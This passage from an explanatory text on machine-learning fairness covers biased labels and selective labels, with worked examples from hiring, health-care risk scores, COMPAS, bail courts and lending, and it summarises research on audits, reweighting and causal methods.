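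|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Group 1 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

In the second, the raters made no mistakes, but fewer members of group 1 were qualified.

| Accurate raters | Truly qualified | Wrongly failed | Recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Group 1 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

An employer sees only the last column, which is the same in both tables. Collecting more features does not help. If raters sometimes fail qualified people but never pass unqualified ones, then for people with features x in group a,

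P(Y = 1 | x, a) = (1 − γ(x, a)) × P(Y* = 1 | x, a),

where γ is the share of qualified people of this kind whom the raters failed. The records reveal only the left-hand side. A recorded probability of 0.4 could mean a true probability of 0.4 and no errors, 0.5 with a fifth of qualified people failed, or 0.8 with half of them failed. The same ambiguity exists for every x.

Kusner and Loftus argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) that choosing between such explanations takes experiments, expert knowledge and openly stated assumptions. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

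### Evidence from outside the records

The most direct check is an audit sample. The employer could draw 120 of the 600 people in group 1 whom the raters failed, mix them with failed applicants from group 0, and ask a new panel to mark them all without seeing their group or the old verdict. If the first table is right, the panel should find about 20 qualified people among the 120. That result would imply that the raters wrongly failed between 60 and 140 members of group 1, which would rule out the second table if the panel's own judgements are sound.

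A second measure of the outcome can serve the same purpose if it doesn't share the first one's faults. In hiring, a work-sample test might work. Later job performance is less useful because the employer knows it only for the people it hired.

A randomised test can show whether raters treat groups differently. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name. Applications with names that suggested a Black applicant received significantly fewer callbacks. Such a test doesn't show how many labels in a historical dataset are wrong. Kusner and Loftus also warn that it can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of race are as easy to change as a name.

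Expert review provides the weakest proof of the four, but it often comes first. Someone who knows how the records were made, such as an officer who knows where the patrols went, can say which errors are plausible and what to test.

Software can also suggest which labels to check. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied labels that outline an object in an image, such as a tumour. They trained models on part of the data, predicted the outlines in the rest, and counted the pixels where a confident prediction contradicted the label. To test the method, they shrank the outlines on some photographs of women's faces and left the men's unchanged. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk, and to 15.0% when half were. For men it stayed at about 3%.

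Ordinary accuracy figures were misleading on the same photographs. As the share of wrong outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the faulty labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct outlines.

The method has two weaknesses. First, when every outline for women was wrong, the model learned the errors and the warning signal weakened. Second, on photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers had added any errors. That gap could reflect worse labels or harder images. The hiring archive has the same problem. A model that scores 500 members of group 1 at 0.8 would flag the 100 whom the raters failed, whether or not those people were really qualified. The flags are useful for choosing whom to re-mark, but they don't measure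 bias by themselves. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tests a related approach on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, estimating how much each training record affects a model.

### Medical spending as a measure of need

The best-documented case of a biased label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors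 to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the health of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease at a given score. These measurements are a useful check because the count of conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and poor access to care could distort that too.

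The bias came from the algorithm's target, and race was not an input. The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs (Y*) but had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending (Y). It predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, low trust in the health system, and doctors' prejudices. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understated Black patients' needs, and the algorithm would have passed an audit that checked calibration against spending.

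To estimate the harm, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no algorithm could know in advance. A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target:

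| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more illness but less spending, which is a drawback if the aim is to save money. There was some reason to use spending as the target, since the programmes are partly meant to reduce it. But they do so mainly by preventing emergencies, and avoidable spending would reflect that better.

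Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with spending, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers offered free help to other developers, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study.

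*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) studied these patients again to test how much data a method called AEquity needs to spot a bad target. It reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 people, 3% of the data, was enough to pick out the target that minimised the bias. An audit can therefore use a small sample, but only if somebody has already recorded a better outcome to compare.

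### How much hidden crime would change the verdict?

Criminal justice has no direct measure of reoffending comparable to a blood test for illness, so risk tools usually use rearrest instead. How badly unequal policing distorts that measure probably depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites limited evidence that unequal enforcement plays little part in arrests for violent crime, and much stronger evidence that it matters for drug offences.

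Since nobody can count the hidden offences, they used a sensitivity analysis, which measures how large an error would have to be to overturn a finding. Their measure, α, is the share of a group who reoffended without a recorded arrest. They assumed that no arrests were false and that the records were complete for black defendants, so α stands for the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants. They call both assumptions implausible but convenient, and show how to relax them.

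The groups' recorded reoffending rates in the COMPAS data differ by 12 percentage points, so an α of 0.12 would make the true rates equal. Some people argue that COMPAS's unequal error rates merely reflect unequal reoffending, so it is natural to ask whether they would disappear in this case. Of every 1,000 white defendants, 390 had a recorded reoffence, and COMPAS had rated 187 of them low-risk. It had rated 140 of the other 610 high-risk. Adding 120 hidden reoffenders gives these error rates for white defendants:

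| Hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 48% |
| 120, rated like the recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% |
| 120, all rated low-risk | 29% | 60% |
| 120, all rated high-risk | 4% | 37% |

The false positive rate for black defendants was nearly twice the recorded 23%, so even 29% leaves a wide gap. In the second row, the gap is wider than it was in the records. Fogliato and colleagues found that, at this cut-off, no arrangement of the hidden reoffenders could make the groups' error rates equal. COMPAS would therefore still have unequal error rates if the groups reoffended equally, and most arrangements would make the disparities worse.

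The favourable finding that COMPAS's scores were calibrated turned out to be fragile. With an α of 0.07, COMPAS might fail a standard calibration test however the hidden reoffenders were spread across the scores. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if all had a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the groups was already largest. Limiting how many could share a score raised the number only to 30.

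A finding that a tool is biased can be just as fragile. Using Pennsylvania sentencing records, Fogliato and colleagues built a tool that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had escaped arrest. A court that lowered white offenders' scores to correct this apparent bias could be reacting to an error in the arrest data rather than in the tool.

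These figures assume the errors are arranged to overturn each result while affecting as few people as possible, and they don't show that such errors happened. But a difference in arrest rates of this size is quite believable for minor crimes, so a calibration test against rearrest is weak evidence about reoffending.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the extra features can make predictions worse when the label is biased.

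Take two people with two arrests each last year. One lives where police catch half of all offences, so this person committed four. The other lives where police catch a quarter, and committed eight. Suppose that next year's offending falls halfway between a person's past number and the average of four:

| | Offences last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|
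| Heavily policed area | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Lightly policed area | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, even though that person is less likely to offend. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, so it predicts arrests less accurately but does less harm when used to predict crime.

The general result compares a model that uses features X with one that also uses an extra feature F. Both predict the recorded outcome Y, but the errors are measured against the true outcome Y*:

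error with F − error without F = v − 2c.

Here v is the variance that F adds to the predictions among people with the same X, and c is the average covariance between those predictions and Y*. Since v is never negative, F makes the predictions worse, or at best no better, whenever c is zero or negative. If the predictions are linear in F, this happens when, among people with the same X, F is related to Y and Y* in opposite directions or is unrelated to Y*.

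In the hiring archive, for example, a model that uses the postcode gives qualified applicants a score of 0.84 in the north and 0.96 in the south, while a model without it gives them 0.90 everywhere. The true value is 1 for all of them, so c is zero and v is 0.06² = 0.0036. Using the postcode therefore raises the mean squared error against the truth from 0.0100 to 0.0136, even though it lowers the error on the records.

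An employer can calculate how F relates to Y, but must assume how it relates to Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried a range of assumptions on 25,918 felony arrests in one American county, simulating the future crimes that the records could not show. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if, among people with the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend. If they were sufficiently more likely to offend, including the neighbourhood improved predictions. When labels contain only random errors unrelated to the features, adding features generally helps, as the conventional advice holds.

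The health-care data included a measure of need, so models could be tested against it. In an earlier version of the work, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future spending, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health, which left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size tested, selecting patients with the smaller model brought in more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A developer who has only a biased target can therefore still reduce the harm by leaving out some features. The researchers recommend collecting true outcomes for even a small group of people, because a group too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which features to drop.

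### Scoring applicants on written criteria

Dropping features one by one doesn't work when the input is text. Developers usually turn documents into embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise their content, and no single number stands for gender or address. Isley and colleagues instead ask experts which criteria should count, have a language model score each applicant on those criteria, and train the predictor on the scores alone. They call the list of scores a rubric embedding.

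They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points, and the researchers treated these points as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's points and lowering women's by an average of b, with some random variation, and increased b from 0 to 2.5.

To measure a model's bias, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and other cues, and compared the predictions. They proved that if the prejudice in the labels depends only on gender, then

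bias = bias₀ + 2b × g.

Here bias₀ is the bias the model would show if trained on the unaltered points, and g is how much more likely the applicant seems to be a man, judging from the embedding, when the application is the male version. For ordinary embeddings g was 0.912, so the model inherited nearly all of the injected prejudice. With b at 1, it favoured the male version by about −0.67 + 2 × 0.912 = 1.15 points. With b at 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% admitted almost no women.

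The −0.67 means that the model slightly favoured women even when nobody had altered the labels. Isley and colleagues attribute this to useful information missing from the embeddings. If that information is related to gender, the model uses signs of gender in its place. Consistent with this, the bias disappeared when they added more features. The same thing could have happened at Amazon, whose experimental hiring software marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Most people blamed prejudiced hiring records, but missing information about the job could have had the same effect, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which was the cause.

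The rubric had 396 measures, which the researchers developed with the admissions staff:

- 335 on academic record, such as grades in particular courses;
- 39 on letters of recommendation;
- 14 on essays;
- 8 on work history.

None of these scores recorded gender, so changing an application's gender cues should not change them, and g should be close to zero. Models trained on these scores showed virtually no bias. At every level of b, these models also selected the classes with the most even gender balance and the highest original points.

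Two simpler remedies did worse. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar cues from the applications, a classifier could still predict gender from the embeddings with a ranking score of 0.81 (0.5 is chance). Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removed the measured bias, but it also "corrected" the −0.67, which penalised women.

The result on extra features offers a theoretical explanation for the rubric's success. If the rubric captures everything that affects an applicant's true quality, the rest of the application can only help a model predict the prejudice. Consistent with this, models that used the full text predicted the biased points more accurately than the rubric models did, and the original points less accurately.

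This is promising evidence, but the test suited the method. It treated the officers' own points as the truth, and staff from the same programme had helped to write the rubric. The injected prejudice also applied equally to every woman, whatever her application contained. The researchers left out methods that hide gender in a representation, arguing that these push towards equal admission rates even when one group is better qualified. The results therefore don't show that a rubric would beat a fair representation. A rubric that leaves out group membership is also poorly suited to some medical predictions, because membership can help predict risk.

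### Could the criteria carry the same prejudice?

The experts who write a rubric often work alongside the people who made the old decisions and may share their prejudices. The admissions rubric includes the rank of an applicant's previous institutions. If the raters had failed everyone from one low-ranked college, a model could use rank to fail that college's applicants again. Letters of recommendation reflect the prejudices of whoever wrote them, and a measure of seniority can count against people who took time off to raise children. Swapping names and pronouns would not reveal any of these problems.

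A model can give even good criteria bad weights, because it still learns the weights from the old decisions. Isley and colleagues give the example that if women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, the model may learn to undervalue public service. In their test, the share of women selected stayed stable as the bias b rose, but real prejudice may be more closely tied to what women have done than the bias in the test was.

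The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to a model trained on the whole application, which can copy the same prejudices through features that nobody chose. A written criterion is easier to challenge, because an outsider can ask why college rank is included, remove it, and see who gains a place. An institution could also ask outsiders to write a second rubric, then have a blind panel re-mark a sample of the applicants whom only one rubric would select.

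## What if past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded?

A bank learns whether applicants repay a loan only if it approves them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them on bail. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because the records contain an outcome Y only for people who received a certain past decision T. A new panel can re-mark a rejected job application, but nobody can observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that was never made. A model trained on these records can go wrong even if every recorded outcome is correct, because past decisions determined whose outcomes were included.

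### How prejudice can end up favouring its target

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, half the applicants are strong and would repay 90% of the time, and the other half are weaker and would repay 60% of the time, so 75% of each group would repay if everyone received a loan. Loan officers approve everyone in group 0 but only the strong half of group 1. They identify the strong applicants through interviews and write nothing down, so strong and weaker applicants look the same on file.

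An engineer could train a model on this archive in three ways:

| What the model predicts | Records used | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | approved applicants | 75% | 90% |
| Repayment, with every refusal counted as a failure | all applicants | 75% | 45% |
| The officers' approval | all applicants | 100% | 50% |

The model trained on approved applicants favours group 1, the group the officers discriminated against. The other two models disadvantage group 1, as the officers did. Counting refusals as failures wrongly records 300 people who would have repaid as having failed to repay, which is label bias again.

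Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that this pattern is general. They call it bias reversal: the more prejudiced the past decision-makers were against a group, the more a model trained on the selected outcomes favours it. Let μ(x) be the average repayment rate among members of group 1 with features x, and let U be the amount by which an officer's private information raises or lowers one person's chance. The officer approves anyone for whom μ(x) + U is at least c. A model trained on the approved applicants then learns

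μ(x) + E[U | U ≥ c − μ(x)].

A more prejudiced officer sets a higher c for group 1. This removes the approved people with the lowest U, which raises the average U of those who remain. In the example, U is +0.15 for strong applicants and −0.15 for weaker ones. Only the strong applicants get loans, so the model learns 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90.

Police officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion and so find contraband less often. A model trained on the search results therefore rates Black pedestrians as less risky. Rambachan and Roth simulated this with records of more than 350,000 searches under New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and deleted the least promising searches, using a lower cut-off for Black pedestrians. As the gap between the cut-offs grew, fewer Black people landed in the riskier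 half of the predictions, but more did when the model predicted whether someone would be searched or treated everyone unsearched as carrying nothing.

The theorem compares degrees of prejudice and does not show that the resulting model is fair. In the lending example, the model overrates group 1 by 15 points, so a bank that relied on it would make more bad loans than it expected. The theorem also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly and that, apart from prejudice and some random error, officers judge people accurately. The pattern might be different if officers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than the other. If the model cannot use group membership, the effect can be in either direction, depending on which recorded features act as proxies for it.

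### Why a fairness correction can backfire

An auditor who has only the approved applicants' outcomes will find nothing wrong with the officers' decisions. Everyone with a recorded repayment had received a loan, so the recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups. But of the applicants who would have repaid, the officers approved 100% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is zero under every policy, even an unfair one.

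Testing a new model on the old records is more informative, but it can also mislead. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied models that satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded population and are then used on everyone. They call the unfairness that remains "residual unfairness." It can arise even when the old officers used only information on file, so that every score is correct.

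Suppose the files do show who is strong, and a new lender wants to approve only strong applicants. In each group, this would approve 450 of the 750 people who would repay, a true positive rate of 60%. In the records, however, the rate appears to be 60% in group 0 and 100% in group 1, because group 1's recorded repayers are all strong. To equalise the recorded rates at 60%, the lender rejects 200 of the 500 strong applicants in group 1. That group's true rate falls to 36% while group 0's stays at 60%, so the correction makes a fair plan unfair.

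Kallus and Zhou express the remaining gap as a difference between two changes. For each group, take the true positive rate among everyone and subtract the rate on the records. The gap left after the correction is

(change in group 0) − (change in group 1) = 0 − (0.36 − 0.60) = 0.24.

Equalising true positive rates on the records removes unfairness only if past selection distorted both groups' rates equally. If past lenders gave one group more benefit of the doubt than the other, the distortion is usually unequal. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, equalising the rates on the records at any level from 58% to 95% left the underprivileged group worse off.

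This is consistent with bias reversal. When past decisions held a group to a stricter standard, its approved members look unusually creditworthy. A lender who applies one cut-off to everybody then favours that group, whereas a lender who equalises true positive rates raises the group's cut-off.

Kallus and Zhou also used the stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, then adjusted it so that innocent people of every race were equally likely to be selected for a search. To estimate what would happen if police used the model across New York, they reweighted the stops to match the city's mix of races and precincts.

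| Innocent people wrongly selected | Among people stopped | Among city residents |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

A version adjusted for equalized odds left smaller gaps, from 15% for white residents to 22% for white Hispanic ones. These estimates assume, implausibly, that the people police stopped resemble everyone else of the same race in the same precinct, even in how suspicious their behaviour looked. The figures therefore illustrate the problem well but don't reliably measure its size in New York.

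### Giving more weight to unusual approvals

The same reweighting can serve as a remedy. It weights each approved applicant in proportion to 1/P(T = 1 | X, A), where T = 1 means approval. Suppose the officers had approved 50 of the 500 weaker applicants in group 1, and 30 of them had repaid. Each of the 50 had a 10% chance of approval, so each counts ten times, and together they represent 500 people, of whom 300 would repay. Adding the 450 repayers among the strong applicants gives the correct total of 750 out of 1,000. A lender using these weights would see that approving only strong applicants gives a true positive rate of 60% in both groups.

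Reweighting requires files on the refused applicants, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of a loan. In the original example, the officers never approved a weaker member of group 1, so there is nobody to give extra weight to. The officers must also have decided using only what is on file, a condition known as missing at random. If they had interviewed the weaker applicants and picked the 50 most reliable, the weights would count each member of an unrepresentative group ten times.

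Emergency medicine shows how badly things can go when this condition fails. Doctors confirm that a coronary artery is blocked by threading a tube to the heart (catheterisation), which they do for only a few patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on catheterised patients. The models used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. They ranked catheterised patients well, with scores of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

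The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The models scored only 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days, which means that patients they rated as safer tended to be in more danger.

The explanation starts with heart disease that does not show on an ECG. Suppose 10% of patients have it, whatever their ECG looks like, and a further 30% of patients with an alarming ECG have disease that does show. Doctors test 90% of patients with an alarming ECG. When the ECG is normal, they rely on symptoms and blood tests, which lead them to test 80% of the patients with hidden disease and 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 patients of each kind:

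| | Tested | Ill among the tested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming ECG | 900 | 40% | 40% |
| Normal ECG | 125 | 64% | 2% |

A model trained on tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true among tested patients, but only because doctors had other reasons to worry about those with normal ECGs. In a simulation of this mechanism, weighting patients prevented the reversal when the weights were based on everything the doctors knew, but not when they were based on the ECG alone. A hospital would rarely have all of that information on file.

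Changing what the models were trained to predict helped more. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on a Chinese dataset of 18,909 patients whose arteries had all been examined, then tried them on the same untested emergency patients. A model trained to detect heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which tend to show on an ECG, scored 0.71, while one trained to detect unstable angina, which often doesn't, scored 0.31. The tenth of patients whom the angina model scored highest had a 5.7% chance of a major cardiac event, compared with 34.3% for the tenth it scored lowest.

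The exact scores are uncertain because a cardiac event within 30 days is an imperfect measure of a missed blockage. But the study tested both models on the same patients and the same outcome, so a poor outcome measure would not by itself explain why one model ranked patients correctly and the other ranked them backwards. The study did not compare demographic groups. If doctors need stronger evidence before testing patients from one group, the distortion would presumably be worse for that group.

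### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Court data offer a way to account for unrecorded information. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The defendants a strict judge detains therefore resemble some of those a lenient judge releases, even in ways the case file doesn't record.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used this to compare algorithms with judges, in a method they call contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, and a court wants to know how an algorithm would do if it released 800:

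1. Take the 900 released defendants, whose behaviour is known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk, and treat the riskiest 100 as detained.
3. Count the misconduct among the remaining 800, and compare it with the record of a judge who released 800 out of 1,000.

The method doesn't require guessing what detained defendants would have done if released. But it can't assess an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and its result is unreliable if that judge heard few cases. It also assumes that the algorithm would have detained the same 100 people as the lenient judge.

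In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimate what the misconduct rate among all defendants would be if a judge released everyone. They could measure this rate from the cases of a "supremely lenient" judge who released nearly all defendants, but no such judge exists. Instead, they plot each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

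In the lending example, suppose several officers handle randomly assigned applicants from group 1, and each approves strong applicants before weaker ones.

| Share approved | Repayment among the approved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 76.7% |
| 100% (nobody does this) | 75.0% |

A straight line through the officers with approval rates of 80% and 90% reaches 74.6% at full approval, very close to the true value. A line through the officers with rates of 50% and 80% reaches 71.3%. The further the line extends beyond the data, the more the estimate depends on its assumed shape, so the method needs some decision-makers who approve nearly everyone.

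In New York City's bail courts, misconduct (failure to appear or a new arrest) is recorded only for defendants whom judges release, but some judges release 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. They trained an algorithm on released defendants, without using race, and set it to release 73% of people, as the judges had. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate that used only the released defendants was 1.2 points lower. The missing outcomes hid little of the discrimination here, perhaps because the judges released most people. The difference between the two estimates could be much larger for a lender that refuses most applicants.

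In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later used the same data to build a better algorithm. They estimated how much each feature, such as prior convictions, differed between Black and white defendants who had the same potential for misconduct. They then subtracted that difference and trained a linear model on what was left. A conventional model had given Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. The new model removed this gap and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error.

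The researchers call this a rare "free lunch", but the gains in accuracy and fairness came from separate steps. Correcting for the missing outcomes alone cut the error by about 12.5%, because the conventional model had learned only from released defendants but the court would use it on all defendants. That correction hardly changed the racial gap, and removing the gap then slightly reduced accuracy.

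Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, generalize the approach by treating the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, something that affects which decision a person gets but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Decision-makers must differ in how they treat people with the same recorded features, and assignment must be unrelated to unrecorded factors. They note that random assignment guarantees the second condition. It does not guarantee a third, that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whom to release. A judge who also imposed stricter supervision on the people they released would violate this condition. Employers rarely assign applicants to recruiters at random, so these methods may be harder for them to use than for courts.

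### Working out what the missing outcomes could change

A lender that didn't assign any loans at random can still calculate how wrong its figures might be. In the original example, 450 of group 1's 1,000 applicants received loans and repaid, and 500 never received a loan. The group's repayment rate would be 45% if none of those 500 would have repaid and 95% if all of them would have, so the true rate must lie between these bounds, whatever the officers learned in their interviews.

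Bounds this wide are rarely enough to support a conclusion, but modest assumptions narrow them. Suppose the lender assumes that refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones, and at least half as often. The refused group's rate is then between 45% and 90%, and the overall rate is between 67.5% and 90%, a range that includes the true figure of 75%. The lender can state the assumption and report how far it could be weakened before the conclusion changed, as Fogliato and colleagues did for hidden reoffending.

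Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to the accuracy-fairness frontier. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and unfairness by the gap in acceptance rates. Missing outcomes affect the evaluation of both the algorithm under review and every alternative, so an auditor can't assume that refused applicants would have defaulted when judging one algorithm and would have repaid when judging another. Liu and colleagues therefore check every possible way to fill in the missing outcomes, and use the same one for every algorithm in a comparison.

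Sometimes the recorded outcomes are enough to show that an algorithm is not on the frontier, even though others are missing. Suppose a bank's current algorithm refuses everyone with a certain kind of file. In past data, the bank had 1,000 such applicants in each group, approved 700 of them, and was repaid by 630. Even if all 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, refusing all 1,000 makes at least 630 mistakes per group, while approving them all makes at most 370. If such applicants make up the same share of both groups, approving them leaves the gap in acceptance rates unchanged, so the current algorithm cannot be on the frontier.

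Liu and colleagues proved that whenever the data rule out a yes-or-no algorithm in this way, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. If outcomes are missing at random, the exact frontier can be estimated by weighting. The method is too new for anyone to know how often real historical data can rule out an algorithm. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data, and where past decision-makers refused most people, too many outcomes will probably be missing to tell whether many algorithms can be ruled out.

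### Approving people in order to learn

The most reliable way to address missing outcomes is to collect some of them deliberately. The bank could hold a lottery among the 500 refused applicants in group 1 and lend to 50 of them. About 30 would repay, so the bank would estimate a repayment rate of 60% for refused applicants and 75% for the whole group, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This works even though the officers' interviews are unrecorded, because the interviews don't affect who is chosen in the lottery. Lending to 200 applicants instead of 50 would halve the margin.

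The bank takes on about 20 defaults to get this information, and those borrowers may also be worse off for having had the loan. The best amount of exploration therefore changes over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) balances the losses from learning against the value of better decisions later. In the simplest case, where the lender ignores individual features, the best policy is to approve people above a threshold that gets stricter as the lender records more outcomes. A new lender should start by approving some applicants it expects to lose money on, because it will learn the most from them.

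Exploration matters more when decisions change the people who apply next. Someone refused a loan this year may have a thinner credit history next year. Valdrighi and colleagues studied lenders in this position, who use a second model to predict the outcomes of the people they refuse. They proved that the measured gap between the groups' repayment rates is

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

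where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the amount by which the second model overestimates their repayment. In the original example, a model trained on approved members of group 1 would predict 90% for the refused half, whose true rate is 60%. With r₁ = 0.5 and ε₁ = 0.3, group 1 appears to be 15 points more creditworthy than group 0, when the true gap is zero.

A lender that tries only to shrink the measured gap could therefore succeed by making its predictions worse for one group. Valdrighi and colleagues guard against this by requiring the measured gap and the error term each to stay below half the permitted gap. Their algorithm also rewards the lender for approving a wider range of people, which improves the second model. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm was about as fair and profitable as one with access to every true outcome.

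They assume that decisions depend only on recorded features. This holds when an algorithm makes the decisions, but not when officers relied on interviews. A bank whose records come from such officers would first need to decide some applications by lottery. Courts and hospitals have less freedom to do this, because releasing a dangerous defendant or catheterising a healthy patient can do serious harm. A hospital could instead follow a sample of untested patients and record what happens to them, as Schubert and colleagues did. This would not reveal who had a blocked artery, but it would show whether the model ranked the patients backwards.

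## Can a causal model separate prejudice from the effect of a treatment?

When a lottery decides who gets a loan, comparing the winners with the losers shows the loan's effect. In most historical data, a doctor or loan officer decided who got the treatment or loan, so an institution that cannot experiment has to work out from the records what would have happened if they had decided differently. It cannot do this just by predicting outcomes accurately.

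Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. The doctors give the drug mostly to severe cases but don't record severity.

| | Share given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| What the records show | 50% | 58% | 62% |

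A classifier trained on these records correctly predicts that treated patients recover less often. But if the hospital stopped using the drug for that reason, its overall recovery rate would fall from 60% to 50%.

Researchers describe such situations with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here severity (U) has arrows to the drug (T) and to recovery (Y), and the drug has an arrow to recovery. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(T = 1) for setting the treatment by intervention, whatever the doctors would have chosen. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow into T, fixing T at 1 and leaving the rest alone. Severity then has no influence on who gets the drug, so

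P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70.

The same calculation for do(T = 0) gives 0.50, and the difference is the drug's true effect of 20 points. But the calculation uses severity, which is missing from the files.

### A model that includes past prejudice

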